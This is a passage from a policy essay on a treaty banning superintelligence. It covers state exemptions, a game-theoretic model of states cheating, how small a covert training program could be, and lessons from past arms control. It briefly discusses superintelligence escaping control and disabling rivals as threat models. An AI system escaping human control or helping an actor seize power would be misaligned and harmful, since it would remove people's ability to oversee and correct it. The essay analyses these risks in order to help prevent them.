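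Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A ban that exempted only the state would leave no independent supplier with a comparable system. By that reasoning, a broad exemption could be worse than no ban, because companies would no longer be a counterweight to the state.

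Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, opposes a ban for a related reason. He thinks enforcing one would require an official institution for building superintelligence, under governments that already have armies and police. Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence." A ban may not need such an institution. MIRI's draft provides for inspectors and no laboratory, although Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Ball's objection applies much better to a ban that exempts state programs, which would immediately create the monopoly he fears. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reported a similar warning from him in June, that classified oversight by intelligence agencies could give them control over access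 to the most advanced models.

Other countries would have reason to worry too. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, predicts that the first states to build superintelligence would stop everyone else from following, by force if necessary, and would then control invention as well as weapons. Miotti describes a much smaller case from 2026. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it, and the company had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos.

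Supporters of a national project reply that somebody will hold this power, and that an elected government is a better owner than a chief executive. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that, on the present course, between one and ten people at a private company might control superintelligence with little public oversight. But a ban would stop the company as well, so the relevant comparison is between a government with superintelligence and nobody with it. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that the traditional checks were not designed for such a concentration of power and proposes safeguards like the nuclear chain of command. The American chain of command is a poor model for this purpose because it guards against a rogue officer but gives the president sole authority to order a launch.

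### What a skeptic can still accept

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, treats runaway AI as a staple of science fiction and argues that nobody can ban what does not exist. A reader who agrees has no reason to fear that an army will lose control of its system, but could still expect rivals to race, because governments act on what they believe a program might achieve. The danger of a coup could also remain, since Forethought's scenario requires AI that outperforms top experts in a few fields and still obeys its owners.

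Anyone sure that nobody could control superintelligence should worry little about a government using it to rule, but has to hope that officials come to agree. If the US and Chinese governments both believed that whoever built superintelligence first would lose everything, neither would want an exemption, although each might still fear the other's recklessness. The pressure on rivals to keep building is therefore greatest while governments think control might be possible. The White House describes AI as a race to win and shows no sign of believing that superintelligence can't be controlled.

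### Narrower exemptions

A treaty could give armed forces a higher training cap than civilians. Since nobody knows which size of training run would be dangerous, any such cap would be a guess. The cap would also loosen over time. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, military models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will in about two years match models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. Rivals would need inspections to know that the military had stayed under its cap, and the state would still have stronger models than anyone it governed.

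An exemption for defensive testing would be nearly as broad as a blanket one if each state judged its own purposes. An agency would not need an exemption to test its networks against existing models, since MIRI's draft lets people go on running them. It would need one to train a model that is better at breaking into networks and test against that, and it would then own that model. Leahy and Alfour describe Mythos as superhuman at both finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, so the same model could serve defense or attack. Outsiders could not tell the purpose from the training run.

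It would be safer if other governments had to approve each test, as they could under MIRI's exemption for safety evaluations. The American and Chinese vetoes would reassure each country about the other but would not make a very large run safe.

The remaining option is to keep every limit on military sites but inspect them less intrusively, which MIRI's draft allows. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors might check that a military data center has only slow cables, without reading anything stored there. This check would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow links. Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to keep private, since American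 and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it at the site and see the code and data.

A country's own regulator could not replace the foreign inspectors. *A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan that Miotti co-wrote, relies on national regulators that are independent enough of political leaders to enforce it. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticizes this, using cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to show how such enforcement can fail. Few regulators are very independent of their own country's intelligence services.

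The table shows how far each kind of exemption answers the four objections.

| Exemption | Loss of control | Rivals keep building | Companies take shelter | Government power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state program | No | No | No | No |
| Higher cap for the military | Only if the cap is below the danger point, which nobody knows | Only if rivals can check it | No, up to the higher cap | No |
| Defensive testing, judged by each state | No | No | No | No |
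| Defensive testing, with rivals' approval and inspectors | Only for small runs | Largely, between the approving states | Yes, if the approval names the site and staff | Partly; foreign governments gain a check, citizens do not |
| Same limits, gentler inspection | Yes, if inspectors would catch a violation | Yes, if rivals trust the instruments | Yes | Largely; the state gains no stronger models |

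Scher and colleagues worry that even gentler inspection could look unfair to countries whose sites are inspected fully. Gentler inspection could still satisfy a government that wants an exemption mainly to protect its secrets, since most of what a military data center does is unrelated to training AI. A government that wants to build superintelligence would gain nothing from it and would probably refuse to sign.

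## Fear of a rival's secret program

A government that does not want to build superintelligence may still start a covert program in breach of a ban because it suspects that another government already has one. Even a false suspicion can have this effect, as Soviet beliefs about American germ weapons did. Whether a ban holds therefore depends partly on how sure each government is that the others are complying, and on how small a secret program could be.

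### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind. He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them to guarantee their safety. Each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. The others cannot be certain that the power is only for protection, so they gather more of their own. This can happen even if nobody wants to conquer anyone.

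Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that two factors make the dilemma severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. If defending is easier, a state can make itself safe without acquiring the means to overrun its neighbors. The second is whether the means of defense look different from the means of attack. A fixed fortress does not alarm neighbors because it cannot invade them, whereas a tank can serve either purpose. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and neighbors cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

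Superintelligence would probably fall into that worst case. Many people expect its first owner to be able to disable every rival, so moving first would be a huge advantage. And from outside, a data center training a model for drug discovery looks like one training a model for war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors who looked closely enough to separate military from civilian AI would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. This might prevent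 false alarms about ordinary military systems, but it would do little about a covert program, whose owners would leave off the watermark.

James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that the first mover would gain so much. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks, would not let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, change its routines at random and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second would be poorer and weaker but still safe from invasion. His argument is less reassuring for a system far beyond human ability, because nobody can list what it might invent. Karl Mueller adds that governments act on what their leaders believe AI can do, so a false belief that a rival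 is close to a disarming strike could be as dangerous as a true one.

### A model of the decision to cheat

A small model shows how fear of a rival and fear of the technology combine. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. Two states have signed a ban, and each decides in secret whether to comply or to cheat by building superintelligence. Each state values the possible results as follows:

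- V if both comply.
- W if it succeeds and its rival does not.
- −S if its rival succeeds and dominates it.
- −L if a project ends in disaster, which hits both states equally.

Any project causes disaster with probability d. We first assume that a second project adds no danger and that two racers are equally likely to win.

If the rival complies, a state that cheats can expect (1 − d)W − dL, while one that complies gets V. The gain from cheating is therefore

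A = (1 − d)W − dL − V.

If the rival cheats, the danger of disaster exists whatever the state does, so it drops out of the comparison. A state that complies will be dominated unless disaster comes first. By cheating, it turns that result into an even chance of winning or losing, and its gain is

B = (1 − d)(W + S)/2.

A state's gain from cheating is B if its rival cheats and A if its rival complies. B is always positive, so a state that is certain its rival is cheating does better to cheat too. A can be negative, because starting a project when the rival is complying creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, a state can expect to gain by cheating whenever pB + (1 − p)A is above zero. When A is negative, p must exceed −A/(B − A).

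Suppose V is 3, W and S are both 10, L is 100 and d is 10 percent. The state's expected results are then:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 3 | −19 |
| State cheats | −1 | −10 |

Here A is −4 and B is 9, so cheating is the better choice once the chance that the rival cheats exceeds 4/13, or 31 percent. If d is 20 percent, A falls to −15 and B to 8, and the threshold rises to 65 percent. If d is below about 6.4 percent, A is positive and cheating is always the better choice, even against a rival known to be honest.

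When d is 10 percent, both states do best if both comply. Yet a state that thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival has a covert program will start its own. The rival can reason the same way, so both may cheat just because each expects the other to. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they cooperate, but any hunter who doubts the others chases a hare instead. When d is below 6.4 percent, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state cheats whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that neither cheated.

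The threshold depends on the stakes. If V rises from 3 to 6, the threshold at a d of 10 percent rises from 31 to 44 percent. Scher and colleagues suggest that one way to raise V is to offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, they would see both a smaller prize (W) and a smaller penalty for coming second (S). Halving W and S moves the threshold to 65 percent.

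More rivals make compliance harder. If each of five capable rivals had only an 8 percent chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheated would be 34 percent, which is above the first threshold. A ban would need to hold well beyond the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years.

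A weaker competitor should be less tempted to cheat. If a state expects to win only one race in four, B drops to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 47 percent, while a state that expects to win three in four has a threshold of 23 percent. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies similar reasoning to China. It describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, for joint US–Chinese regulation of AI. The group thinks that China might accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same logic, the United States would have to fear disaster more than China does, or trust inspectors more, before it agreed.

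Inspections could help even where d is low. When d is 5 percent, a state that cheats against an honest rival has an expected payoff of 4.5, compared with 3 for complying. Suppose inspectors catch a covert program with probability q before it can do harm, and a state that is caught loses both its program and the benefits of the ban, leaving it with a payoff of 0. The expected payoff from cheating falls to 4.5(1 − q), which is less than 3 if q is above one-third. Sabotage, which the model leaves out, would also lower the payoff from cheating.

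### If a race makes disaster more likely

The assumption that a second project adds no danger is convenient and probably wrong. Let d₁ be the chance of disaster with one project and d₂ the chance with two. If W and S are equal, the gain from joining a rival's race is

(1 − d₁)S − (d₂ − d₁)L.

With the earlier numbers and a d₁ of 10 percent, this gain reaches zero when d₂ is 19 percent, which is the combined risk from two projects that each carry an independent 10 percent risk (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). If d₂ is higher, a state does better to comply even if it knows that its rival is cheating. The table shows, under both assumptions, how strongly a state must suspect its rival before cheating becomes its better choice.

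| Danger of one project | Cheating pays if a second project adds no danger | Cheating pays if the two risks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | Always |
| 8% | When p exceeds 16% | When p exceeds 49% |
| 10% | When p exceeds 31% | Never |
| 20% | When p exceeds 65% | Never |
| 50% | When p exceeds 91% | Never |

The right-hand column is encouraging, but a head of government would find it hard to act on. At a d of 10 percent, the state that complies accepts an outcome worth −19, including a 90 percent chance of domination by its rival, to avoid a race worth −19 or slightly less. Few leaders would accept that chance of domination based on a risk estimate that scientists cannot pin down.

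A race that adds a lot of danger can also tempt a state to build openly. Suppose that one careful project has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, but two rushed projects have a 20 percent chance. Each state would then want to be the only builder, but would stay out if the other had clearly begun. This is a game of chicken, which a state wins by committing first and letting its rival find out. Secrecy would defeat the purpose, so a state might cheat openly or leave the treaty.

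*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, and it shows how competition could raise the danger. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces the team's speed by one unit. The fastest team wins, and the result is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. If the result is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to its rival. In a disaster, every team gets 0.

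When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. Let s be the leader's safety level and e the enmity between the teams. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e), or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It stays behind only if s is no greater than Δ/e. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), the highest safety level that keeps it ahead is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the chance would be 40 percent. A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe and still win, which helps explain why some governments want a lead before negotiating.

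Armstrong and his coauthors found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A ban's inspectors would produce this kind of information. It would be useful while the ban held, but if the ban collapsed, each state would know how much safety it had to give up to get ahead. Teams in the model cannot choose to stop, so it describes a race after restraint has failed.

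In their Perry World House papers, Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about which danger is worse. Brundage is more worried about the speed of competition. He thinks companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps is more worried about a long period before AGI in which states have to guess at each other's progress and may guess wrong. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. In the model, Brundage's concern is d and Kreps's is p. Her worry applies especially to a ban, which would deliberately prolong the period of guessing, possibly for decades. Under a ban, inspectors would have to provide the transparency she expects from an open race.

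### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Opponents of a pause often argue that whoever stops first loses, and President Trump takes a similar line. In September 2026, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he did not want to give up the American edge over China. His allies call the safety worries overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Someone with these views would put a low d and a large W and S into the model, which makes cheating the better choice almost regardless of what the rival does.

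In the first version of the model, the argument is right that stopping alone is worse than racing. A state that stops while its rival builds gets −19, compared with −10 if it races too. But a treaty requires both states to stop, and if they do, each gets 3. The argument counts against a treaty only if inspectors cannot bring suspicion below the threshold, or if the danger is so low that a state does better by building alone than by halting with its rival.

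Campaigners for a ban put d far higher and reply that nobody wins such a race. If d is 90 percent, the benefit of succeeding alone hardly matters, and a state would have to be 99 percent sure that its rival was cheating before cheating was worthwhile. Two governments that both believed this could keep a ban with fairly modest inspections. But if one government puts d at 5 percent and the other at 90, the first will want to cheat, and the second, knowing this, cannot trust its signature. Persuading the less worried government that d is higher might then do more for the ban than adding a hundred inspectors.

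The American government has no single view on this. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump's new task force on "super intelligence", by which he means AI in general, has to reconcile fiercely divided Cabinet factions. The president's own public position is clearer. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a column from the week of the UN meetings, contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of other governments, including Xi Jinping's.

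Chinese leaders have sounded more open to limits for some time. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against disorderly competition in AI between countries. But a state gains from its rival's compliance whether it plans to comply or cheat itself. In the table for a d of 10 percent, a cheating state gets −1 if the other state complies and −10 if the other state doesn't. Honest and dishonest governments therefore both have a reason to praise restraint, so American officials can learn little from the praise. Beijing can learn more from Trump's remarks, since a president who planned to comply with a ban would gain nothing by talking about winning. Chinese planners who take him at his word would have to assume a high chance that an American program would continue in secret.

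### How small a covert program could be

How much a state suspects its rival depends partly on what the rival could hide. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft treaties leave unmonitored, would need about two years at full use to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap with 16-bit arithmetic. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so the same cluster would then need only a year. A treaty that counts operations without specifying the number format leaves a twofold gap.

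A much larger gap comes from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many AI tests into one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, twice the threefold rate Scher and colleagues used. A year of threefold gains could cut the time the 16 chips need to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model from two years to eight months, and a year of sixfold gains could cut it to four months.

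In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that lower the starting point too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies pace themselves by a shared measure of progress. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records, and credited rapid progress in algorithms (figures summarized in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the size of the company's training runs, and that gains could speed up as AI does more of the research. Anthropic has since June recommended regulating models from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, according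 to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

One H100 at full speed performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year, so a state would need about 3,200 of them to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year. At 2025 prices they would cost around $100 million, and the chips alone would draw a little over 2 megawatts. The satellites Miotti describes can find data centers that use as much power as small cities, but a data center this small would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The table shows how many chips a state would need for the same ability in later years if the gains continued.

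| Years from now | Chips needed at threefold gains a year | Chips needed at sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 530 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 |

With sixfold annual gains, a model as good as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2026 could be trained on a legal, unmonitored cluster within three years. With threefold gains, it would take nearly five. Real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of a chip's rated speed, so a planner should double or triple the chip counts. This delays the dates by at most a year. The lower rows are still shaky because they extrapolate a trend from very large runs to tiny ones.

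A secret program might not have to start from nothing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU wrote its AI Act, the first large training run used 90 to 99 percent of the total compute. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later steps, such as extra training in reasoning and learning from a stronger model's outputs. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first run, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. A military laboratory could download a free model and do only the later steps. The drafts cap this work at 10²³ FLOP, but an army with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks and then go past it.

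Governments willing to break rules can get chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, against American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Running together at full speed, that many H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days, although the smuggled chips are certainly not all in one place. This evidence is only a partial guide to a ban, because China had no duty to help American investigators find the chips, whereas it would under MIRI's agreement. But sellers' records are one of the main ways to trace chips, and the records for smuggled chips will often be false.

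The AI Futures Project is more confident. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a program using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on the data centers.

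The group published its estimate before Anthropic's figures came out. Readers of the forum LessWrong saw the problem within a day. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on tracking chips, and another user concluded that the pause in the plan could not last as long as hoped. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He guessed that matching the company's Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods. If he is right, a few thousand chips could still do the training run.

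These numbers are for copies of models that companies have already built. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a state would need 320,000 H100s running at full capacity for a year, and hiding them would be a huge undertaking. If methods became six times as efficient each year, the state would need only about 9,000 after two years.

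### Whether limits on research would slow the gains

MIRI's draft addresses shrinking programs by restricting research. The gains of threefold or sixfold a year come from thousands of people at many companies, who run experiments on vast numbers of chips and often publish the results. A covert program benefits from this research without doing the work itself. If the ban stopped most of it, the program would have to make its own discoveries.

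Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, so a covert program with little compute would progress more slowly. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a covert program with as many researchers as the open industry but only 1 percent of its research compute would progress about one-eighth as fast. If the industry cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, the covert program would cut it only about 1.25-fold. An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take around twenty years to fit under the 10²⁴ cap, instead of two and a half. With a tenth of the researchers as well, the program would be even slower.

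Small programs may also get less out of each discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory limited to small runs would miss most of the benefit. Davidson expects this to have only a small effect on how fast AI might improve itself, but the effect on a program with a few hundred hidden chips could be large.

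A serious weakness of the twenty-year estimate is that the ban would let governments keep their existing AI models, which can do research. If the models made each hidden researcher ten times as productive, the program in the example would advance at almost half the speed of today's industry, even with 1 percent of its chips. Running the models would use some of those scarce chips, so the program would be slower than that, but nobody has a good estimate of how much slower. The cheating state's researchers would also keep working while everyone else's had stopped.

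MIRI's ban and the AI Futures Project's plan differ on that last point. Under the plan, licensed companies would keep training stronger models in monitored data centers, up to a ceiling that both governments raised together, so that a hidden laboratory would keep falling behind. Under a full halt, the best legal models would stay as they were, and even a slow covert program would eventually pass them. But the plan requires companies to publish advances in training methods, which would help the hidden laboratory, and if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have far more chips and stronger models than they would have under a halt. A halt with strict research limits would give a cheater less to build on, but inspectors would have to keep finding the cheater's chips for as long as the halt lasted.

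## When states accept limits on useful weapons

Governments rarely agree to limit weapons they want. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, most of it under no agreed limit. Agreements with formal verification are rarer still. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen on nuclear weapons since the Second World War and only two major ones on other arms, covering chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. A ban on superintelligence would have to be another of these rare agreements, and political scientists have several theories about what leads states to limit a weapon.

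### Inspectors see too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states rarely accept limits on useful weapons. A government could end that fear by letting its rival send enough inspectors, free to enter any building without notice, to catch almost any violation. Such inspections would cost far less than an arms race, but governments usually refuse them.

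In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm itself and another watches it. If the watcher expects the other to arm, it can attack, impose sanctions or build weapons of its own, all of which waste resources. A deal saves that waste. The watcher can use the saving, S, to reward the other state for staying unarmed, and the threat of losing the reward has to outweigh the temptation to arm in secret. Leaving out a small discount for delay, this requires

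[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and k is the cost of the attempt. T is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment. The watcher notices an unfinished effort with probability τ. It always learns of a finished one, because a state with a new weapon has every reason to use it in bargaining.

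Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, T is 60 and k is 2. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher must catch a third of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, it must catch 65 percent. If the chance stays at 10 percent but the prize grows from 60 to 80, it must catch 56 percent. A ban on superintelligence would require a high catch rate because the prize could be enormous and a secret effort gets easier as training needs fewer chips.

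One of Coe and Vaynman's results weakens the common objection that some weapons are too valuable for states to limit. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however valuable the weapon. The inspected state would lose nothing by allowing more inspection, so it could keep allowing more until the other side was satisfied. The result assumes that a cheater makes only modest progress between inspections. An AI project that went from harmless to decisive in a few weeks would violate that assumption.

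In practice, inspectors also learn things they did not come for, such as where a base is weak. The inspecting state may then prefer attacking or building more weapons to keeping the deal. So no deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three rivalries, including the one between the United States and Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its forbidden weapons programs by 1996. The office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Inspectors of a superintelligence ban could face much the same problem with intelligence agencies, because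 the people best placed to hide a forbidden training run also guard a state's most sensitive legitimate secrets.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, but checking limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because France would have learned how little Britain could do to defend it. During the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but talks succeeded in 1972, once the superpowers could count missiles by satellite. They accepted inspectors in 1987 only after devising inspections that revealed less.

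These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the obstacle is clearly large. But three chosen cases can't show how often it was decisive. Skeptics have a simpler explanation. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, builds on the strategist Colin Gray's argument that arms control must fail, and calls it fanciful to expect hostile governments to limit the capabilities their goals depend on. With such governments, there would be no deal to inspect. Britain and Iraq don't fit this explanation well, since Britain was hiding weakness and Iraq had already stopped the programs in question.

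Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the model to AI. He starts with the 1963 talks on ending nuclear tests, in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. In AI, Daley expects stronger analysis to help inspectors find a forbidden training run in a data center's records, but also to let them infer more about everything else in those records.

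### When civilian and military versions look alike

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose "dead zone" Kreps and colleagues apply to AI, use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military version from a civilian one by its appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how long it takes to convert. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look reveals secrets about much else.

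Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, artillery, combat aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

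In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. In the late 1970s they tried to ban weapons that attack satellites, but three rounds of talks failed. One difficulty was that a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

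AI looks like the worst case for arms control, and Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They suggest limiting how states use it instead, but acknowledge that others could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Limits on use are therefore a poor remedy for a system that might disable every rival. Their forecast also extrapolates from other kinds of technology, because they left out those that merely improve weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI is closer to those than to a drone. Few governments have tried to limit such technologies. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects on similar grounds, arguing that AI rivalry is an industrial contest over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed to limit.

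A cap on training compute avoids part of the problem. Inspectors need not know whether a run above 10²⁴ FLOP is for a hospital or an army, because the rule forbids both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have needed to tell a truck factory from a tank factory. The harm to ordinary life would have been absurd. A compute cap is much less drastic, since people could go on using existing models, but it also gives up civilian benefits to make verification simpler. It does not solve the problem of integration, because the data centers would still be full of other people's secrets.

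### The conditions for restraint

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth surveyed attempts to limit weapons from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, ask whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. Their account, combined with the two theories above, suggests five conditions that favor an agreement:

- The weapon has modest military value, or something else does nearly the same job.
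- Using it, or racing to build it, hurts the user as well.
- Few states have to agree.
- Others can check compliance without exposing too much.
- Each side expects the other to respond in kind if it breaks the rule.

Military value matters most in whether states accept limits on a weapon. Armies gave up poison gas far more readily than nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but also more useful. States can also abandon a weapon because it endangers their own troops. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that Allied troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried one. Agreement is also easier when fewer states are needed. The Cold War's main treaties needed only two signatures, but that advantage is disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kroenig and Marine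 (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that China's growing arsenal has made two-country treaties inadequate.

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans tend to last longer than rules about use. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, which allowed some attacks but not others, collapsed under the pressure of war. This is a reason to be wary of limits on the use of military AI, and a point in favor of banning development. But "no AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas", as Scharre and Lamberth point out, and "no superintelligence" would be little clearer.

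They also advise that a ban on a new weapon should describe its purpose instead of technical details that may change. A declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany later released the gas from canisters instead. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a technical detail, and better algorithms are already making it less effective. The general promise in MIRI's draft would not go out of date, but inspectors could not measure compliance with it.

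The historical record may make arms control look more effective than it is. If states mostly give up weapons they hardly need, a long list of successful bans is weak evidence that they would give up one they want badly. Three agreements show how much a ban's success depends on how useful the weapon is.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. In 1995, after a campaign led by the Red Cross, governments added a protocol to a treaty on inhumane weapons. The protocol forbids the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors and does not expressly forbid production, but it has held well. It is the clearest case of states stopping a weapon before armies relied on it.

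States gave up little when they banned blinding lasers. Armies may still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, and the protocol does not cover accidental blinding from such lasers. Armies may also use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and serve much the same purpose. Scharre and Lamberth credit the ban's success partly to this narrow scope. Existing AI models might similarly substitute for superintelligence in everyday military work, but a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no substitute.

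The wording of the blinding-laser ban would also be hard to copy. A weapons designer has to choose to build a laser that blinds, and that choice is evident in the device. A laboratory could train a general system for peaceful research and end up with a superintelligence, which a ban based on the developer's intent would not cover.

### Battleships at 5:5:3

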